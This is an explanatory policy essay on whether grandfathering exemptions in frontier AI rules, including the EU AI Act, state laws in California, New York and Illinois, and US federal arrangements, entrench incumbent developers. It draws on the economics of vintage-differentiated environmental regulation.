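# Grandfathering in frontier AI rules: whether exempting incumbents entrenches leaders and creates holdouts

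## What grandfathering is and the forms it takes

Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a set date from a new rule, either permanently or for a time. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, includes a temporary exemption. Suppose one company put a large language model on the European market on 1 August 2025, and a rival released an equally capable model there the next day. The Act's duties for such models, which include publishing a summary of the training data, began on 2 August 2025, so the rival had to comply immediately. The first company has until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. For the year after that date, it can fine the rival for a missing summary but cannot fine the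 first company.

People disagree about how much such gaps matter. An exemption may shield the companies that lead AI development from competitors, reduce what they spend on safety, or give latecomers a reason to refuse the rules. It may also be necessary to get any rule adopted.

The word "grandfathering" comes from American voting laws. Between 1890 and 1908, several Southern states introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and property requirements. Some then exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote before the Civil War, so the requirements kept Black citizens off the rolls but spared poor whites. The US Supreme Court struck down such clauses in 1915. The term now covers any exemption for what existed before a rule.

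Scholars define grandfathering slightly differently. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, uses the term for allowing parties who already took part in an activity and obeyed the old rules to ignore the new ones. He adds that the same reasoning can cover parties who acted when no rule existed, which is closer to the position of an AI developer facing its first regulation. Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treats grandfathering as the most common type of a broader class of rules that set tougher standards for plants, cars or other units that enter service later. His usage covers milder standards for old units as well as complete exemptions.

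### The AI terms these rules use

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models at a given time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026. Since each new release changes the list, lawmakers need something to measure, and most have chosen training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

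Compute is a practical measure for deciding which models a rule covers, because developers can estimate it before a training run, regulators can check it, and capability tends to rise with it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, lists these advantages and the main weakness: compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, and a fixed threshold then misses models it was meant to cover.

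The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk", a distinction that matters for exemptions. *Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission's rough guide is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate text, audio, images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission says is meant to capture the most advanced models.

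A high-risk AI system, by contrast, is defined by its use. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the listed areas. Products such as lifts and toys can also contain high-risk systems. The model is the trained component and the system is the product built around it, so a tool that ranks job applicants may be a high-risk system running on a general-purpose model. Such a product can fall under two exemptions with different dates.

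### What the exemption attaches to

Drafters of an exemption have to specify what it covers. In the August 2025 example, it covers a single model. Such an exemption loses value as the model becomes outdated, because the company's next model isn't covered.

An exemption can also cover a product type, including units sold after the rules begin. The EU chose this for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the rules begin may keep supplying units of the same type and model without extra duties, as long as the design stays the same. The rules for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027. A tool that first reached a customer in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to new private customers in 2029, competing with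 an equal tool from 2028 whose maker had to meet every requirement.

Companies and individuals can hold exemptions too. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011), a survey of how American environmental rules treat what already exists, describes public lands where Congress barred new grazing permits but let established graziers stay. In the Sabinoso region of New Mexico, twelve permit holders kept the right to graze up to 1,700 cattle a year on land that had become protected wilderness. Exemptions can also belong to countries, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

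An exemption for a company or a state is broader than one for a model because it can cover things the holder has not yet built. An exempt developer could train new models under the old terms, while a developer with only an exempt model could just keep using that model.

### How long it lasts and what ends it

A grace period ends on a fixed date, after which everyone must comply. US rules gave owners of existing underground storage tanks until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them. After that, owners could be fined up to $11,000 a day for operating a substandard tank. Years later, government auditors estimated that more than a quarter of the tanks were still out of compliance. Deadlines leave little room for argument about when the relief stops, but Huber notes that they invite lobbying for generous dates and lose credibility if regulators fail to enforce them.

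A permanent exemption has no end date. The owner of an old lawnmower, for example, can run it for as long as it lasts, however strict the emission standards for new lawnmowers become. This is tolerable partly because lawnmowers wear out. A trained AI model is a file of numbers and doesn't wear out, although its owner may retire it because newer models are better or cheaper to run.

Many permanent exemptions come with a modification trigger, a clause that ends the exemption once the owner changes the exempted thing enough. The best-known example is in the US Clean Air Act, which exempted old coal-fired power plants from the standards for new plants until an owner modified the plant. The AI Act has the same kind of trigger for high-risk systems. Article 111, as amended and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the new duties to older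 systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs".

A trigger gives the owner some control over when the exemption ends. This can make a political compromise possible, but it also gives the owner a reason to avoid the change that would end the exemption, and both sides a reason to fight over what counts as a change. Lawmakers can instead make the exemption last until a regulator decides. Under US hazardous-waste law, existing facilities kept a looser standard until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, and the looser standard lasted for years. The agency's workload would have caused the delay even without manoeuvring by the owners.

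### Dates and thresholds

A rule can define what it covers by age, using a cut-off date, or by size, using a threshold for a measure such as training compute or revenue. Only a cut-off date produces grandfathering in the ordinary sense, but a threshold can help established companies or newcomers, depending on which activity it restricts.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, helps newcomers. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, fall only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A small company founded in 2020 gets the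 same relief as one founded in 2026, while an older company with revenue above the threshold gets none.

A cap on training can do the reverse. A law might limit the compute used to train new models but leave finished models alone, at a time when the largest existing model took 10^27 FLOP to train. If lawmakers set the cap at 10^27, a newcomer can still match the leader's training compute, but nobody may exceed it. If they set the cap at 10^26, the leader keeps a model trained with ten times the compute that any newcomer may legally use. The lower cap grandfathers the leader even if the law never mentions a date, because the leader keeps something that others can no longer acquire, much as the New Mexico graziers do.

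Exemptions for small developers and exemptions for existing models therefore tend to favour different companies, and evidence about one does not apply to the other. A single statute can contain both. SB 53 exempts smaller firms from its heavier duties. It also exempts models already on the market from transparency reports, which it requires only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

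A fixed threshold can also cover more developers over time. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. The projections for 2030 are 357 and 239 models, respectively. A threshold that exempts nearly every developer at first could eventually cover many of them, unless lawmakers change it or the revenue test excludes them. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates.

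The table gives one example of each form. It also includes two alternatives to an exemption, financial help and a uniform rule, both of which Huber describes. Lawmakers can combine these approaches. For example, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 imposed new spill liability on the whole industry at once but gave existing ships a schedule for meeting its double-hull requirement.

| Form | Example | Position of what already exists | Position of a later arrival |
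|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | US emission standards for lawnmowers | Owners may use old machines indefinitely | New machines must meet the current standard |
| Permanent exemption with a modification trigger | EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Must comply from the start |
| Grace period | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Providers have until 2 August 2027 | Must comply from the start |
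| Financial relief | Free emission allowances based on past pollution | Existing emitters receive allowances they can sell | New emitters must buy allowances |
| Uniform rule | US oil-spill liability from 1990 | Liable at once | Liable at once |
| Size threshold | California's revenue line of $500 million | Age makes no difference | Small developers escape the heavier duties |

### Choosing what to compare an exemption with

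Exemptions may protect incumbents from competition, reduce investment in safety, or keep later companies or states from taking part. These are separate effects, and an exemption may have some without the others. None of them can be determined without specifying whether the alternative to the exemption is the same rule for everybody or no rule.

Stavins expects exemptions for old plants to slow their replacement and so make regulation less cost-effective in the long run than an equivalent rule that ignores age. He also warns that the delay can leave pollution higher than it would have been with no regulation. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

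An exemption's effect on competition depends on whether it is compared with a uniform rule or with no rule. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $2 million for a new model and $5 million for an old one, because adding safeguards afterwards is harder. If old models are exempt, the incumbent pays nothing and a later entrant is $2 million worse off than the incumbent. If the rule applies to both, the entrant is $3 million better off. With no rule, they are level. The exemption therefore leaves the entrant's relative position $5 million worse than a uniform rule would, but only $2 million worse than no rule would. A fall in the number of new companies after a rule takes effect cannot show how much of the damage came from the exemption and how much from the rule itself.

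Compared with a uniform rule, grandfathering reduces safety investment by whatever developers would have spent on bringing older models up to standard. Compared with no rule, its net effect is the safeguards that new models gain minus any harm from developers keeping older, less safe models in service for longer.

The effect on participation is harder to judge, because an exemption changes the behaviour of both the states that receive it and those that do not. A state may stay out of a treaty that favours the leading AI powers and say that it would have joined on equal terms. Testing that claim would require comparing the treaty with a version that binds every state alike. But the leading powers might have rejected that version, leaving no treaty at all, and a treaty with several holdouts could still be better than none.

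## What frontier AI rules exempt today

As of December 2026, the clearest grandfathering in AI law is in one article of the EU's AI Act. American states mostly base exemptions on size instead. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with the leading companies, but in June 2026 it also used export controls against two models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had already released.

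### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 111 of the AI Act covers AI that was on the market before the Act's duties began. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote parts of it. The widest exemption, in Article 111(2), is for older high-risk systems whose design doesn't change significantly. The exemption covers the businesses that use a system as well as the company that sells it, so it also applies to an employer using an exempt hiring tool.

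The provider of a new high-risk system must manage the system's risks, train it on data that meets quality criteria, write technical documentation and secure it against attack. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The provider of an exempt system does not have to do any of this.

The exemption has no end date for private customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. A vendor that sells the same unchanged tool to a supermarket chain and a city council would have to bring the council's copy up to standard by then, but not the supermarket's. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border and visa databases, have until 31 December 2030 if they are in service before 2 August 2027, under Article 111(1) as reproduced in Eduverse's consolidated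 text.

The exemption doesn't cover practices that the Act bans outright. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for that purpose and to systems without reasonable safeguards against it. It took effect on 2 December 2026 for old and new systems alike, after about four months' notice.

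### A cut-off date that is still in the future

The Digital Omnibus also changed who can qualify for the high-risk exemption by delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. In the amending regulation, the European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

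The postponement gave every provider more time to comply, and it gave companies 16 more months to launch a hiring tool and still qualify for the exemption. Most cut-off dates protect only companies that were active when lawmakers wrote the rule. This one is still a year away, so a start-up that launches a hiring tool in spring 2027 will get the same exemption as a vendor that has sold one since 2020. Companies that enter the market after 2 December 2027 will be at a disadvantage, as will established vendors that redesign their products.

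The rule that one early sale protects later units of the same design comes from recital 39 of the amending regulation. A recital is an introductory paragraph that guides how courts and regulators read an EU law but doesn't create duties. The recital uses the term "grace period", but for private customers the relief is an exemption that ends only if the design is modified.

The one-unit rule suits manufactured goods better than software, because a manufacturer may sell the same lift for years while software vendors update their products constantly. Under recital 39, the exemption continues while the design "remains unchanged" and ends on "any significant change", which leaves the status of minor changes unclear. Neither the recital nor Article 111 defines a significant change. A vendor that put a newer language model in an exempt hiring tool might have to comply in full, including with the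 conformity assessment, so it has a reason to keep the old model.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Frontier models get a much narrower exemption. Article 111(3) gives general-purpose models released before August 2025 only a grace period, which ends in eight months, on 2 August 2027, even for models left unchanged. The Commission's guidelines relieve providers of some retraining of these older models but don't extend the general exemption past that date. Models released since August 2025, including all of today's leading ones, never qualified.

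The open-ended exemption therefore covers high-risk uses of AI, while the most powerful models have only a grace period. One product can involve both. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a language model released in July 2025 and first sells the tool in November 2027. By then the model's grace period will have ended, and its provider must have published a summary of its training data and met its other duties. The hiring tool can still stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

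Another grace period, in Article 111(4), has just expired. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output as artificial. The EU gave systems already on the market an extra four months, until 2 December, so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market. The duty now applies to all these systems, regardless of when they were released.

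The Act also makes allowances for size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending text, smaller firms may file simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems and scale their quality management to their size. This relief now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Their maximum fine is also the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. None of this depends on a company's age, but new companies are usually small, so the allowances tend to help entrants.

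### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have enacted frontier AI laws: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes them as using the same core template. All three now use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties. New York first defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

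California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The table compares its main duties with those of the two laws that follow it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
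| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers must hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

None of the three laws has a cut-off date that exempts older models or developers from the whole law. The closest provision to grandfathering, found in SB 53 and the other two laws, exempts existing models from transparency reports until the developer deploys a substantially modified version.

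Most other duties cover old and new models alike. A large developer's safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk, must cover its frontier models, including earlier releases. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers of any size must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes an injury, that involves one of their frontier models.

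The states define a frontier developer slightly differently. California's law, in AGORA's copy, defines one as someone who "has trained" a frontier model or begun to train one. New York uses the same words, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to a person who "trains" such a model. Read literally, the Illinois wording might exclude a company that stopped training frontier models before the law took effect. A company that still trains them would be covered, along with its older models.

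Each law gives large developers considerable say over when a modified model requires a new transparency report. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide this. A developer could set a high threshold and keep updating an old model without reporting on it, although it would have to publish its criteria and follow them.

The revenue threshold creates a much larger exemption. Developers below it still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses, but they don't need a safety framework or summaries of their risk assessments. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones that neglect their duties don't face those fines.

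The test counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small subsidiary of a large firm gets no relief. It doesn't count investment, so a new lab with billions of dollars in funding and few customers would have only the lighter duties until the January after its annual revenue passed $500 million. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that models from smaller companies could one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to pass further legislation.

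From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Because the rule covers operating a model, it applies even to models released before that date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires details of the company's ownership and contacts. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, regardless of when they started.

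The Illinois timetable slightly favours companies that are already large. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the governor signed the law on 7 July 2026. Companies already above the revenue threshold on that date have almost 18 months to prepare a framework and arrange audits. A company that first crosses the threshold after 2028 will have 90 days before the audit requirement applies, and no extra time for the framework. It could see its revenue approaching the threshold and prepare early, so the practical difference is probably small.

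These laws may not last in their current form. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Until Congress passes such a law, the state laws remain the main binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers.

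### Voluntary federal arrangements

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with companies, though others, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have proposed legislation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

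CSIS attributes the government's growing concern to Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. After Anthropic's restricted release of the model in April, the White House considered a review process that would require developers to show that powerful models were safe before releasing them. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the government early access to their models.

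Testing before release does not cover models that are already public, but this gives their owners no legal advantage because companies with new models can also decline to take part.

The White House then reached an accord with six companies, which signed voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

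The six companies in the accord have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These commitments concern how a company is run, so they do not obviously depend on the age of its models.

Companies that didn't sign the accord have no commitments under it. This exempts new entrants, but also Microsoft, an established company. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did so on the current terms, the six signatories would already have auditors and controls in place, while other companies would have to set them up.

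### The June 2026 order against released models

A developer may not be able to keep offering a model it has released. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

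A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so much of what is known about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic.

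Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, argued that this did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, 18 days after issuing it.

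The order restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though they were already on the market. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had the capability at issue. Ordinary grandfathering does the reverse, applying the strictest rules only to products released after a cut-off date. The order shows that the US government can restrict a released model without an AI statute, but one short-lived national security order is weak evidence of how a future licensing law would treat existing models.

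### Whom each rule favours on its face

The table classifies each rule by its terms, not by its measured effects on competition. A rule favours incumbents if it treats existing products or companies more leniently than equivalent later ones. It favours entrants if it spares companies that are small or outside the leading group.

| Rule | Who gets relief, and from what | When the relief ends | Favours on its face |
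|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 111(2), private customers | High-risk systems on the market before the rules start, from everything except the Act's bans | When the design changes significantly | Incumbents, including anyone who launches before the cut-off |
| EU Article 111(2), public authorities | The same systems, from the same duties | 2 August 2030, or an earlier significant design change | Incumbents |
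| EU Article 111(3) | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025, from the duties for such models | 2 August 2027 | Incumbents |
| EU Article 111(4) | Generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026, from marking their output | Ended 2 December 2026 | Neither now; incumbents until then |
| EU allowances for smaller firms | Small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies, from some paperwork and the highest fines | When the company outgrows the category | Entrants |
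| State revenue lines | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, from the heavier duties | The year after revenue passes the line | Entrants |
| State transparency reports | Models deployed before the law took effect, from publishing a report | When the developer modifies the model substantially | Incumbents |
| State incident reports | No relief for older models or smaller frontier developers | Not applicable | Neither |
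| Illinois audits | Large developers, from hiring an auditor | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later | Incumbents, slightly |
| Federal testing before release | Companies that choose not to take part | No set date | Neither |
| White House accord | Companies that have not signed | No set date | Entrants |
| June 2026 export control directive | No relief for the two released models it named | Directive ended 30 June 2026 | Neither |

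## The case that exemptions protect incumbents and delay safer replacements

Economists and lawyers who oppose grandfathering argue that exempting an old power plant from a new rule makes it more valuable, because competing new plants must bear compliance costs that it avoids. Its owner then keeps it running longer and lobbies to preserve the advantage, while newcomers put off building cleaner plants. The argument grew out of American air-pollution law, and critics of the EU's AI Act now make a similar one about Article 111.

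*What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) estimates that an old coal plant's exemption under New Source Review, a Clean Air Act programme, is worth at least $150 million. Full pollution controls raised the price of a new 600-megawatt plant from about $600 million to $750 million, and fitting them to an existing plant would almost certainly cost more. A new plant therefore needs much lower running costs to compete with an exempt one.

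### How an exemption lengthens the life of old equipment

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains the delay with a standard model of when firms replace equipment. A firm buys a machine if the machine's lifetime net revenue, minus upkeep and interest, covers the purchase price. Upkeep rises with age, and the firm retires the machine when upkeep equals net revenue. In a competitive market, firms keep adding machines until the last one just breaks even.

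In a simple example, interest is zero and a machine's upkeep starts at zero and rises steadily by 2 a year. If the machine brings in N a year before upkeep, its owner retires it at age T, when annual upkeep, 2T, equals N. Over its life, the machine brings in N × T, or 2T², and upkeep costs T². The remaining T² must equal the purchase price, so a machine that costs 100 lasts 10 years and must bring in 20 a year.

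Now suppose a rule adds 44 to the price of new machines and exempts those already in use. At a price of 144, a new machine must last 12 years and bring in 24 a year, so nobody buys one until net revenue rises to 24. It rises because owners retire old machines without replacing them, which reduces supply, and customers bid up the price of what the remaining machines produce. Output from old and new machines sells at the same price, so the old machines also bring in 24 a year, and their owners run them for 12 years instead of 10. Economists call this tendency to keep old units instead of building new ones "new source bias".

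The exemption also gives owners a windfall. A machine bought for 100 the day before the rule brings in 24 a year for 12 years, or 288 in all. Subtracting the purchase price and 144 in upkeep leaves the owner a gain of 44, which is exactly what a newcomer pays to comply. This assumes prices adjust at once; if they take years to rise, the owner gains less.

The windfall also depends on the machine's age. The table shows what machines of different ages can earn, net of upkeep, after the cut-off date. The last column assumes that adding controls to an old machine also costs 44, and that the owner scraps any machine that cannot earn this back.

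| Age at the cut-off date | No rule | Rule with an exemption | Uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 144 | 100 |
| 5 years | 25 | 49 | 5 |
| 8 years | 4 | 16 | 0 (scrapped at once) |
| 10 years | 0 | 4 | 0 (scrapped at once) |

Compared with a uniform rule, the exemption is worth 44 to the owner of a five-year-old machine but only 16 to the owner of an eight-year-old one, who would scrap it under the uniform rule. Hsu's $150 million figure therefore fits a plant with many good years left. For a plant near retirement, the exemption is worth no more than the plant can still earn.

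A uniform rule would also raise net revenue to 24, so the rule itself causes the higher prices. Compared with a uniform rule, the exemption saves owners money and keeps old machines in use.

Those machines matter most if new ones are much cleaner. If old machines emit 5 units of pollution a year and new ones emit 1, each old machine that runs two extra years adds 8 units. The exemption adds even more pollution when compared with a uniform rule that also covers old machines. Under that rule, a five-year-old machine retrofitted to emit 1 unit a year would produce 28 fewer units over its remaining seven years than an exempt one.

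The exemption may leave pollution higher than having no rule would, depending on how clean new machines would be without one. The figure of 8 units assumes that they would emit 1 unit a year anyway, so the rule brings no reduction to offset the delay. If they would otherwise emit 3 and the rule cuts this to 1, the two-year delay adds only 4 units. The compliant replacement then saves 2 units a year, which offsets the increase in two years.

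Drawing on the economist Gruenspecht's work on cars, Stavins writes that a stricter standard for new units can raise total emissions in the short term and lower them later. Stavins warns that the "short term" can be very long for assets that wear out slowly, such as power plants and buildings.

Two other responses make the delay worse. Owners who expect to keep a machine longer have reason to spend more on maintaining it throughout its life. And if controls make new units more expensive to run, owners use the old ones more. For example, new US coal plants needed scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, and these cost so much to operate that utilities had reason to run their older, dirtier plants first.

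A modification trigger can also block improvements. If an upgrade would end the exemption and cost the owner 44, the owner will refuse any upgrade worth less than that, including one that reduces pollution. Stavins notes that under New Source Review, a change that helped a plant produce more electricity from the same fuel could subject the plant to the new-plant standards. The more efficient plant would probably run more often, so its projected emissions would rise even if emissions across the region fell.

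### Why legislators grant exemptions and owners defend them

Opponents of exemptions argue that lawmakers keep granting them despite these effects because they suit both established firms and politicians.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. An industry may prefer such controls to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since its creation in 1938.

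A pollution limit can have a similar effect. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) describes a model by the economists Buchanan and Tullock in which the limit makes polluters richer. The firms in the model are identical, start out breaking even, and can cut pollution only by producing less. For example, each firm might sell 100 units at $10 before the limit and 90 after it. The smaller supply raises the price to $12. Average cost also rises, to $10.50, so each firm makes a profit of $1.50 a unit, or $135 in total.

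That profit would normally attract newcomers, who would compete it away. A tougher standard for new plants keeps some newcomers out, so established firms may want a rule that is stricter for others than for themselves. In practice, firms can install cleaner technology instead of cutting output. Keohane and colleagues say standards can still raise profits in that case, depending on how strict the standards are.

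The barrier usually also applies to established firms when they expand. Firms with no plans to grow therefore gain most from it, while firms that plan to expand lobby for barriers that exempt their own new plants. A leading AI developer is in the same position as the expanding firms if an exemption covers only its existing models.

Politicians have reasons to favour existing plants and products over new ones. Owners and workers at an old plant know that a costly rule could close it, and they vote in a particular district, while the firms that would build the next plant may not exist yet. Stavins cites California's car owners, who defeated a 1960s plan to make them retrofit their cars, whereas future buyers of new cars had no comparable lobby. Voters are also less likely to notice the cost of controls when it is included in the price of a new plant than when it is a separate bill for refitting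 an old one. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants because the standards look like progress, so few organised groups oppose them.

Once an exemption exists, owners have reason to spend money defending and widening it. In *Grandfathering Coal*, a panel discussion by Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016), the law professor Richard Revesz described how this happened under the Clean Air Act. Congress exempted existing power plants in 1970 partly because many were near the end of their working life, which was then about 30 years. But new plants had to spend more than $100 million on scrubbers, which made the old ones worth keeping. Some were still running 45 years later. Their owners meanwhile pressed for broad readings of "routine maintenance", which did not count as a modification.

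Revesz called the exemption the "tragic flaw" of an otherwise good law. Two other panellists, a lawyer who represented coal plants and a former senior air-pollution official, disagreed.

Keohane and colleagues find the political argument compelling in theory but acknowledge that nobody has conclusively shown that firms demand rules for this reason. One study they cite found that US limits on cotton dust raised the stock-market value of cotton producers, as the theory predicts, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite. Another study they cite found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water-pollution controls even when that producer stood to gain on its rivals. The case that exemptions slow replacement doesn't depend on this dispute, because owners respond to an exemption the same way whatever lawmakers' motives were.

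### The rush to qualify

An exemption can also change behaviour before the rule begins if firms know the cut-off date in advance. Suppose a firm has room for one machine, and its current one is eight years old. Keeping it can earn the firm another 16 under the exemption. Scrapping it and buying a new one for 100 the day before the cut-off leaves the firm 44 ahead. The firm therefore buys the unregulated machine and runs it for 12 years, when it could have waited four years and bought a compliant one.

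New firms can do the same, and if enough of them do, the extra machines hold prices down and the gain of 44 shrinks. Announcing the cut-off date well ahead therefore gives established firms a smaller windfall than a sudden cut-off would, but it leaves more unregulated machines in use.

Keohane and colleagues mention a version of this problem in schemes that give out free pollution permits based on past emissions. Firms that expect such a scheme have a reason to pollute more beforehand to get more permits.

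Hsu argues that the rush also weakens the claim that exemptions are fair. That claim assumes owners invested in good faith under the old rules, but regulators can't easily tell those owners from ones who were "racing to beat a clock". Exemptions also ignore the losses of firms that had planned a new plant but had not started building it.

### The critics of Article 111

The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems has drawn the same objections. Soares (2026) interviewed three critics for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that spring, while the EU was still negotiating the Digital Omnibus. The final text supports much of what they said, with some limits.

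Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original EU AI Act, said that a hiring system, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely if it reached the market before 2 December 2027 and its maker didn't substantially alter it later. The EU's amending regulation confirms this for systems sold to private employers, though the Act's outright bans still apply. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 under the final text, although Soares gives the deadline as 31 December 2030.

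Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying, said that "a large part" of the high-risk systems released before December 2027 would never have to comply. The regulation allows this, but whether it happens depends on how many of the systems public authorities use and how long vendors leave their designs unchanged.

Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, an earlier analysis of the original Act, said that rapid progress might drive old systems off the market or force vendors to redesign them. But the law firm thought that most high-risk systems serve specific purposes and might never need a significant design change. It also noted that the original Act links "significant changes" to changes that were unforeseen or unplanned, so a vendor might argue that updates it had planned from the start don't count, though regulators could read the vague wording more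 strictly.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and warned of a rush to qualify. He argued that the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems, because they would otherwise face the most obligations. He gave the deadline as the Act's entry into force, which had happened in August 2024, but the deadline is actually the start of the high-risk rules.

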